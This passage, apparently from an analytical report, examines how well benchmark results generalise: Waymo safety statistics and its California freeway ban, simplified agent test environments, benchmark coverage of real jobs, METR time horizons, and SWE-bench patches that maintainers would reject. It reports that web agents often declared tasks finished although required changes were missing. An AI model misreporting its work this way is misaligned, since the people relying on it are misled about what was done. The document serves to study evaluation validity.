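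Waymo also adjusts the benchmark in the other direction, raising the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and it finds 82% fewer of those as well. The result therefore does not depend much on the estimate of unreported injuries.

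Outside researchers reached similar conclusions with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which IIHS published in July, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a driver in those years, so the study excluded interstates and freeways from the human crash and mileage data.

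Teoh and colleagues also had to make the crashes comparable. Companies with automated cars had to report very minor contact, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot, while people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, which left 64 for Waymo's cars in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

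For injury crashes alone the difference was 81%, close to Waymo's own 82%. The two studies are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that companies file with the federal government. But the IIHS researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, so the agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's result comes from its choice of method.

Results varied more by city. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. The San Francisco figure may understate the difference because, as Chen and colleagues explain, some California police agencies record few or no crashes that cause only property damage, which would make the human crash rate look lower than it is.

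Even with freeways excluded, the Waymo and human crashes happened on different mixes of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. None of Waymo's were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where at least 20% of the human crashes happened. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not tell whether Waymo avoided faster roads or was especially safe on them. If it mostly avoided them, part of the 68% could come from the choice of roads, as with Autopilot. The results clearly favour Waymo's cars on the streets they served, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers also caution that the findings may not apply to new locations or other companies.

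### California's freeway restriction

Waymo had driven on California highways for years before it began offering public freeway rides there in November 2025. The problems that followed mostly involved roadworks. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo paused freeway driving in May 2026 after several taxis drove into sections closed for construction. It began returning to freeways in late July. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions.

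On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the decision six days later. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones, which had continued despite Waymo's corrective measures. The order applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

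Waymo then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the places where it had offered them as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, and by early December 2026 there was no report that it had lifted the restriction.

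Losing permission to use freeways does not weaken the evidence for Waymo's safety record on city streets, because both the 82% and the 68% come from comparisons with human driving on surface streets. For the same reason, neither figure could have shown that the cars were ready for freeways. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. Using the 82% to defend the freeway service would mean applying a result outside the domain where it was measured.

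A car that misses a closed freeway lane might also miss roadworks on a city street. The city record already includes any crashes this has caused, and it is still good. The concern is more serious for future deployments, because Waymo may expand into cities where roadworks are more common or look different.

Crash statistics might not have revealed the freeway problem even if Waymo had driven far more freeway miles. The company said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it would not have counted as a crash. A taxi can drive through a work zone many times before it hits someone. The DMV judged how the taxis behaved, which was a better way to assess the danger than waiting for enough crashes to compare.

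### Conditions nobody listed and boundaries the car must recognize

The dispute shows why a written domain is useful. California could remove one type of road and leave the rest of the service running. Researchers could choose human-driven miles from the same cities and exclude roads that Waymo's cars did not use. Both tasks would be much harder if a company claimed only that its car "drives better than a person."

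A written domain still depends on someone thinking of the right conditions. The ODD that California had approved named freeways, all speed limits and all hours, but did not mention construction zones or police traffic breaks. An open freeway and one with cones across two lanes at night fall under the same entry, though they require very different driving. Paoletto also mentions Waymo cars that stopped at intersections during a power cut. The term "city streets" covers those intersections whether or not the traffic lights work.

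Listing more conditions in an operational design domain helps, but the combinations soon become too numerous to test. Five attributes with four settings each allow 1,024 combinations. A fleet may have driven millions of miles in dry daytime traffic and hardly any on a wet freeway at night with roadworks. Good records in rain and on freeways do not guarantee that the car can handle both at once, and a crash rate for the whole domain barely reflects rare combinations because they account for so few of the miles.

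Because fatal crashes are rare, it is harder to show that a car is safe in a particular domain. Goodall cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate of fatal crashes matches the national average. Waymo says its whole fleet has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths. Measuring the rate separately for every road type and kind of weather would take many times as long. Companies must therefore rely partly on simulations, closed-course trials and human supervision when they enter a new domain. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable", but it still validates its cars in each new area before it removes the driver.

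Some boundaries are easy for a car to stay within. A map shows where the approved area ends, and a clock shows when the approved hours end. A limit on "widespread" snow or ice is harder to apply, because the car has to estimate the state of the road from its sensors and determine how much is too much. If it gets this wrong, it may keep driving in conditions its builders had ruled out.

Pulling over when conditions fall outside the ODD is a safeguard only if the car detects that they have. The weakness that makes it drive badly may also prevent it from detecting this. If a car does not recognize a row of cones as a closure, it will neither steer around them nor pull over because of them. Even if Waymo's ODD had excluded closed lanes, the three cars would still have entered the closure on Highway 101 unless they had detected it or someone had told them about it.

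## Test environments prepared for the task

People who test software agents usually build the environment themselves, whereas Waymo's taxis have to cope with whatever is on the road. The testers tend to include what the tasks need and little else, which spares the agent some work that an employee would have to do.

| Simplification | Work it removes |
|---|---|
| The tester supplies only the relevant files | Searching, telling current versions from old ones, noticing that something is missing |
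| Copied websites never change | Finding a button or search box after a redesign |
| A language model plays the user | Getting facts out of someone who is vague, impatient or mistaken |
| Nothing interrupts the task | Closing pop-ups, retrying after errors, checking that the site saved a change |
| The agent starts with every permission it needs | Finding out who can grant access, asking for it, and waiting for an answer |

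To find out how much these simplifications change an agent's score, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without them.

### A drug company built before its tasks

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) tested agents that had to find the right files themselves. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, which they call PharmaCo, from a real company's donated records, rewritten so that none matched a real product or person. In each run, the agent takes the place of one employee on one date and can open everything that employee could open that day, most of which is unrelated to the task.

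Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events in the company's history, such as an audit of a supplier change. The tasks have 72 scoring criteria in all. Each expert also picked a set of files for every task, as the builders of many benchmarks do, but could not add, summarize or rename anything. The sets had a median of nine files, while an employee could see up to 775.

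Three agents, running on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each attempted every task eight times, for a total of 192 runs. They worked four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's files. The tasks, scoring, agent settings and computing budget stayed the same.

The agents met 76.7% of the criteria with the experts' files and 68.0% with the employee's full view, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 15.6). If a company used the 76.7% to claim that these agents can do the eight jobs with the employee's full view, it would overstate their score by 8.7 points, even though the test covered every task.

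Hua and Lian also checked whether the agents had read the evidence each criterion required. Seeing a filename in a list did not count. With the experts' files, the agents read this evidence for 90.4% of the criteria, but with the full view they did so for only 72.8%. The table below counts each criterion once per run and leaves out the few cases where the logs were unclear.

| | Employee's full view | Expert-picked files |
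|---|---|---|
| Read the evidence and passed | 517 | 634 |
| Read the evidence and failed | 97 | 133 |
| Did not read it but passed | 53 | 18 |
| Did not read it and failed | 175 | 63 |

Agents that had read the evidence passed 84.2% of the time with the full view (517 of 614) and 82.7% with the experts' files (634 of 767). Agents that had not read it passed 23% and 22% of the time in the same two conditions. The hundreds of extra files in the full view hardly affected how well agents used the evidence, but they made agents much less likely to find it.

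Suppose the agents with the full view had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' files, and had otherwise passed at their own rates. Their overall pass rate would have been

(767/848) × (517/614) + (81/848) × (53/228) = 78.4%.

That is slightly more than the 76.9% they scored with the experts' files, before statistical adjustment, so the difference in finding evidence is large enough to explain the whole gap.

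This calculation is weaker than an experiment, because the agents may have missed the evidence mainly on harder criteria that they would have failed anyway. In that case, 78.4% is too high. A direct test would leave all the files in place and tell the agents which ones to read. Still, the logs fit the explanation. With the full view, agents opened files or records 28.6 times per run instead of 15.2, and needed 12.1 tool calls instead of 7.8 to reach the evidence.

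### Differences between tasks, experts and agents

The experts' files raised the pass rate on seven of the eight tasks. The largest gain was on the supplier-change audit, where the rate rose from 59.4% to 86.5%. Agents had often missed the evidence for that audit in the full view.

On the validation defense task, the pass rate fell from 78.7% with the full view to 65.7% with the experts' files. Agents found the listed evidence equally often in both environments, but once they had it, they passed 92.9% of the time with the full view and only 78.6% with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that the agents needed to understand the evidence. Even experts can misjudge which records are irrelevant when they prepare an environment.

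Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. Hua and Lian take this as a sign that scores depend on who builds the environment. Some of the difference must be chance, because the experts picked identical files for three tasks, and one of those, the shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference, 13.3 points. Each expert's version of that task had only 30 scored results, so a difference of four results accounts for the 13.3 points. The preparation of another task gives better evidence that the builder matters, because the second expert's first selection left out a file that all 14 criteria needed. A check before the runs caught the omission.

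The agents' ranking did not change. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5% with the full view and 85.8% with the experts' files, Grok 4.6 scored 65.3% and 78.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7% and 66.7%. But Opus's lead over Grok shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7, so a buyer who saw only the prepared test would have underestimated that lead by almost half. Hua and Lian think Opus's advantage lies largely in finding evidence. That can't fully explain the results of all three agents, because the experts' files increased GPT-5.6 Sol's access to evidence the most, but its pass rate rose only about half as much as Grok's.

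Eight tasks in one company are a small basis for a general estimate. The confidence interval almost reaches zero, and the difference ranges from 6.4 to 11.8 points depending on which task is left out. Drug companies also have more long documents than most offices, which may make searching harder.

Even with the full view, the task was simpler than a real job. Nobody else changed files during a run, and reviewers had made sure beforehand that the employee could see enough evidence for every criterion. The agents never had to request access or work out that a document was missing. The 68.0% figure could therefore be too high for a real office. On the other hand, a real employee could ask a colleague where to look.

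### Websites that fail, interrupt or change

Test environments for agents that use websites are similarly simplified. *WebForge* (2026) describes test sites such as WebArena, a widely used set of copied websites, as "sterile" because they omit pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, deliberately added problems to test websites. They wrote 519 tasks for seven websites that they hosted themselves, and had agents attempt each task once on the normal site and once on an altered version, with the same instruction and test of success. In some runs, the altered site listed near-identical products or returned a temporary error. In others, it displayed a "Saved" message without saving anything. The researchers allowed only changes that a competent user could notice and work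 around.

The pass rates of six agents fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The best agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task. Only four people were tested and their scores varied widely, so the human drop is a rough figure, but it is probably much smaller than the agents' drop.

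In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, submitted a product return, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order. On a clean site, an agent can skip this check and still complete the task, because success messages there are true.

A buyer cannot tell from the 22.9-point loss how much a normal clean test overstates an agent's success on the web. Yin and colleagues put a fault into every altered run, chose the faults to test particular weaknesses, and did not measure how common such faults are in real sessions. The average loss would be about 1.1 points if comparable faults turned up in 5% of real sessions, and about 11 points if they turned up in half.

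Ordinary pop-ups also cause trouble for agents. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 149 tasks across ten artificial websites and measured the share of checkpoints they passed. Pop-ups lowered GPT-5.2's score from 55.5% to 39.8%. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint with or without pop-ups, though pop-ups raised their average number of steps from 7.0 to 9.7.

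Some of these weaknesses are easy to repair. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulated network errors for agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, success fell from 42% to 2%. The agents could still do the tasks but needed to be told to refresh the page after such errors, and with that instruction success recovered to 41%. The same instruction helped less on WebArena, where success had fallen from 12.4% to 3.7% and recovered only to 7.1%.

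A copied website also keeps the same design for years. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three websites in six designs, most of them modelled on different eras of the web, and kept the tasks and data identical. A small open model, Qwen-3 4B, scored 22.0% on the oldest design and 18.8% on a modern one. After training on the oldest design alone, it scored 23.0% there but only 9.7% on the modern one. So for this model, testing on a single design was most misleading when the model had trained on that design. The experiment used only small open models, so it shows little about how the strongest agents would perform.

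Comparisons of live and copied websites are hard to interpret because other things usually change too. In *WebChoreArena* (2025), GPT-5 completed 48.3% of tasks on simulated sites and 31.4% of 70 tasks on real ones, but the real tasks were different. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) reports the opposite gap, with five models scoring 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on an offline version of WebVoyager than their developers had reported for the live version. The offline test also had a stricter grader, which checked the site's database and rejected, for example, bookings the agent had never submitted. The drop may therefore come more from the grader than from the websites.

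### Simulated customers

In tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with people and kept the agent, the tasks and the automatic grader the same. The 451 participants played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

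Simulated customers make the agent's work easier mainly by giving it more information. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated customer often gives a full name, email address, order number and date at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to accuse the agent when something went wrong.

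The gap of 14.2 points is the largest that any of the 31 simulators produced, so it overstates the typical error. The agent may not be responsible for all of it. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the grader marked as failures. A participant playing a role may forget a detail or accept a different flight, and the grader then finds the wrong booking in the database. The participants were also mostly English speakers in the United States, and they had no ticket or money of their own at stake.

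*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tau-bench's retail tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing only the model that played the customer shifted the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Subtracting a fixed number from simulated scores therefore cannot correct them.

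### When a clean environment is the right choice

Benchmark designers can reply that they leave out clutter on purpose to measure one skill. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can assess a drug's shelf life learns little from a run in which the agent never found the data. Live websites make this problem worse because, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out, failures there can result from the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limitations. Websites also change, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

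This is a good defense when the aim is to diagnose a failure or compare two versions of an agent under the same conditions. Yin and colleagues could attribute the 22.9 points to their alterations only because they controlled everything else on the sites. A clean environment is also appropriate if the agent will work in one. Some companies have software or staff that give the agent the right files for each job. For them, the score with expert-picked files is more relevant, if the files are picked as well as the experts picked them.

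The defense fails if the claim covers work that the designers removed. A test with nine files picked by an expert supports the claim that an agent meets about 77% of the criteria under that condition, but not that it can do the employee's job, which includes finding those files.

To get from the first statement to the second, a tester needs to know how often the agent would find the evidence. Let F be that share, p the pass rate with the evidence and q the pass rate without it. The overall pass rate is then

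F × p + (1 − F) × q.

With the PharmaCo rates for the full view, p is 84% and q is 23%. An agent that finds the evidence 90% of the time would pass about 78% of the criteria, and one that finds it half the time would pass about 54%. If a test provides the evidence, it mostly measures p, so both agents could get the same score.

When the test environment changes, the ranking of agents is more likely to stay the same than their success rates. The three agents ranked in the same order in both versions of PharmaCo, and *WebChoreArena* found the same order of three models on simulated and real sites. For tests with simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

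Artificial environments can also create obstacles that the real job doesn't have. The simulated customer may fail to follow its instructions, or the builder may forget to supply a tool. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined step-by-step records of agents on tau-bench's airline tasks. They concluded that, because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the benchmark had underestimated leading agents by nearly 50% on pass^5, the chance of succeeding at a task in all five attempts. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong flight in one of those attempts, a capable agent fails the task on this measure.

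## Task sets that cover a small part of the work

Hua and Lian tested agents in a realistic company, but on only eight tasks. An agent could do well on all eight and still fail at most of what a drug company's staff do in a year. Many agent benchmarks are narrow in this way because their designers need tasks they can describe in writing, run cheaply and grade automatically, and a lot of paid work is hard to turn into tasks like that.

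### How designers choose tasks

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming agents, takes its tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. A user's bug report is called an issue. Programmers submit fixes as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official code. Projects also keep automated tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should.

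According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the tasks come from merged pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. The builders kept only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, which left 500 bug fixes. An agent receives the issue and the old code, and succeeds if its fix passes the tests.

This selection leaves out a lot of what programmers do, including problems that nobody wrote down, fixes without a test, and proposals that the maintainers argued about and dropped. Epoch AI describes the remaining tasks as mainly simple bugs. In a sample that METR (2026) examined, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

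A developer can run all 500 tasks on every new model at little cost. Testing whether an agent can manage a sales team would require months, a real team, and a way to tell whether the agent or the market caused the results.

### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

A task that is easy to grade is also easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. A developer can use automatic tests to score huge numbers of attempted bug fixes without paying anyone to read them. Developers can't do this for a business strategy that takes a year to succeed or fail.

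Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: a general index of benchmark scores, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

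The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is also an automatically scored programming test, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, automatic scoring makes it possible to train for a task, but progress depends on what developers choose to train on. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared.

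If agents improve faster on tested tasks than on other work, an unchanged benchmark can become more misleading. Suppose a test covers 20% of the work a claim is about. At first the agent passes 40% of the tested tasks and 30% of the rest, so by the inflation formula the score is 8 points too high. A year later it passes 90% of the tested tasks and 50% of the rest, and the score is 32 points too high, even though the agent has improved on both. The error shrinks if the test score levels off near 100% while the agent keeps improving at the rest.

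### How much of the job market benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with the US labor market. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. Many of the tasks were near-repeats, so they sampled 10,288 and had GPT-5 match each one to entries in O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

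Wang and colleagues matched the tasks to two lists. One sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. The other contains 41 work activities, which they call skills, such as getting information. They define a benchmark's coverage as the share of entries in a list that the benchmark's tasks match.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Job families covered | Skills covered |
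|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional work in many fields | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 418 | 30.4% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop | Shopping online | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 together | | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

SWE-bench, of which SWE-bench Verified is a subset, covers three of the 23 job families. OpenAI's GDPval covers eleven. WebShop has more than 50 times as many tasks as GDPval but covers only two families. All the benchmarks together cover thirteen, leaving ten untested.

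This measure counts more work as covered than the inflation formula does, where coverage is the share of the work that the tested tasks represent. Every job-family figure that Wang and colleagues give is a multiple of 1/23, so one matching task seems enough to count a whole family as covered. A benchmark with a single question about a contract would then count as covering all legal work.

Computing and mathematics, which here mostly means programming, dominates the benchmarks by number of tasks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Physical jobs explain part of the mismatch, since software agents aren't expected to do them. But they don't explain why management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples when 88% of its work is digital by the researchers' estimate. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%. In a single score pooled across all the examples, an agent that failed every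 management task would lose at most 1.4 points.

Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how much it relies on them. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, though most jobs require it.

Wang and colleagues also studied records of agents at work. Agents did best at self-contained activities such as reasoning and producing output, and struggled to coordinate with others. A general claim based on these benchmarks therefore likely overstates how well agents would do in jobs that involve a lot of coordination. But agents also struggled to find information, which benchmarks test heavily, so their weaknesses are not always in the skills that benchmarks neglect.

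One reasonable defense of the focus on programming, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that software is useful in many other fields. An agent that can write programs can also analyze a budget or search thousands of contracts, so its programming score is some evidence of its ability in finance and law. The evidence is stronger if abilities in different fields tend to rise together, as correlations between benchmarks suggest. But general programming tests leave out much of what is specific to a field. For example, an agent might write a flawless program to add up a company's debts without knowing which debts the law requires the company to count.

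All of these percentages depend on how a language model classified short task descriptions. People who checked samples of its labels agreed with about nine in ten. Some of the disagreements had no clear answer, since a task like "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or to computing. A 10% error rate could matter a lot for a category as small as management, but even double its measured share would be under 3%. A language model also sorted each occupation's duties into digital and physical ones. The 88% is a share of listed duties, so it may differ from the share of a manager's hours.

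A match between a task and a job family shows only that the two are related. The task may be a much simpler version of the real work, or come with the right files already picked out, as in half of the PharmaCo runs. Wang and colleagues found that 27% of the tasks needed only one skill.

### METR's time horizon beyond software

METR's time horizon is probably the figure that people most often generalize beyond the tasks it measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople often share the chart of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart is based largely on software tasks.

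According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve for each agent, which gives its chance of success on a task from the human time. If t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

When a task's length t equals the horizon h, the agent's chance of success is 50%. If b is 1 and h is 8 hours, the agent completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

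Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is very fast progress on work that companies pay a great deal for.

METR's task suite used to have few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the early chart, counted only six tasks that take two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. It also pointed out that METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests. The model would then look better at long tasks in general when it had mainly improved at one kind. The critique doesn't show that any developer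 did this.

Even within software, the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

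The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the calculation with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. The speed of progress on METR's tasks is therefore better established than the length of task a model can complete.

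Errors of this size are small next to the 40- to 100-fold gap between METR's main tasks and visual computer use.

The measure is hard to extend to most other work because it requires tasks with a clear pass mark and people to time on them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to the WeirdML problems, but nobody had timed people on those, so it used language models to estimate the human times. It advises taking the results "with a large grain of salt". Legal advice or management would be harder still to measure this way, because experts may disagree about whether an answer is good enough to pass.

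METR has begun to test judgment directly. It had models design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people at the scoring. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the designs useful, unless the bar was set below usefulness. Models seem to be improving at this work, but from a lower level than in coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

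### Success rates within AI research

Success rates can differ just as much within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training run for signs of trouble, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second group complex inference coding.

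At these rates, agents would succeed about 74% of the time for a team whose tasks were nine-tenths monitoring and one-tenth serving code, and about 30% of the time for a team with the reverse proportions. Both teams could truthfully say they used agents for AI research. Both kinds of work would also probably fall into the same job family in Wang and colleagues' scheme, so a benchmark could get full credit for covering computing while testing only the easier kind.

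OpenAI's figures come from real work, so they are more relevant to its researchers than a benchmark score. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over. If they kept for themselves the tasks they expected an agent to fail, the rate across all of their two-to-four-hour tasks would be below 46%. If they mostly handed over tasks they were stuck on, it could be higher. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam calculated a gap in the same direction.

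### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

A task set includes the rule that decides success, and changing that rule can lower a score even if the tasks, agents and answers stay the same. METR measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent passes a task if its patch (its changes to the code) passes the automated tests. In a real project, maintainers also have to accept the patch.

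METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

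Maintainers don't always agree, and some are strict. To adjust for this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness. Based on its counts, they accepted about 37% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

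The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse. A buyer who looked only at the automated scores would have thought the two models about equally good.

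Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for such cases by having maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, so the problem may be more common in other benchmarks.

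METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. But the maintainers also had to judge the code without the automatic checks that projects normally run, which made the review harder than usual.

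The 24.2-point gap applies to three projects and to models that are now more than a year old. Across the five models, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, which would mean that the benchmark was becoming more misleading. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap may be larger or smaller for newer agents, and finding out would require repeating the review with their patches.

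## Purpose-built tools, targeted training and human help

An agent's score also depends on the people who prepared and ran it. They may have designed the scaffold for the test's tasks, trained the model on thousands of similar ones, or helped the agent during the run. The score then partly reflects their ability, which the agent may lack when it moves to other work.

### A scaffold written for six websites

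WebArena is a widely used benchmark of 812 tasks on clones of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and an online shop. The top agent in 2024, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks. That was more than double the rate of the best agent that WebArena's builders had tried, and over 10 percentage points above the next-best agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written procedures by hand for the specific tasks in the benchmark.

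Several Reddit tasks, for example, require the agent to open a user's profile. A general web agent would look for a link to the profile on the page. STeP instead built the profile's address by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, which is quick and reliable on a copy of Reddit that never changes.

If Reddit moved its profiles to addresses containing "/member/", STeP's rule would lead to an error page. A person clicking on links would notice nothing, but STeP would fail every task that depends on the rule until a programmer rewrote it. If 70 of its roughly 291 successes depended on that rule, the change would cut its score from 35.8% to 27.2%. A task can need dozens of such procedures, and the risk of failure grows with each one.

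STeP's procedures would be useless on any website outside WebArena's six. WebArena had no held-out tasks, so its leaderboard could not distinguish an agent that was good at using the web from one whose builders knew the six sites. Kapoor and colleagues don't blame STeP's developers, who had set out to write procedures for tasks they knew in advance. But buyers would be wrong to treat the leaderboard as a ranking of web agents in general.

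### How practice can buy skill

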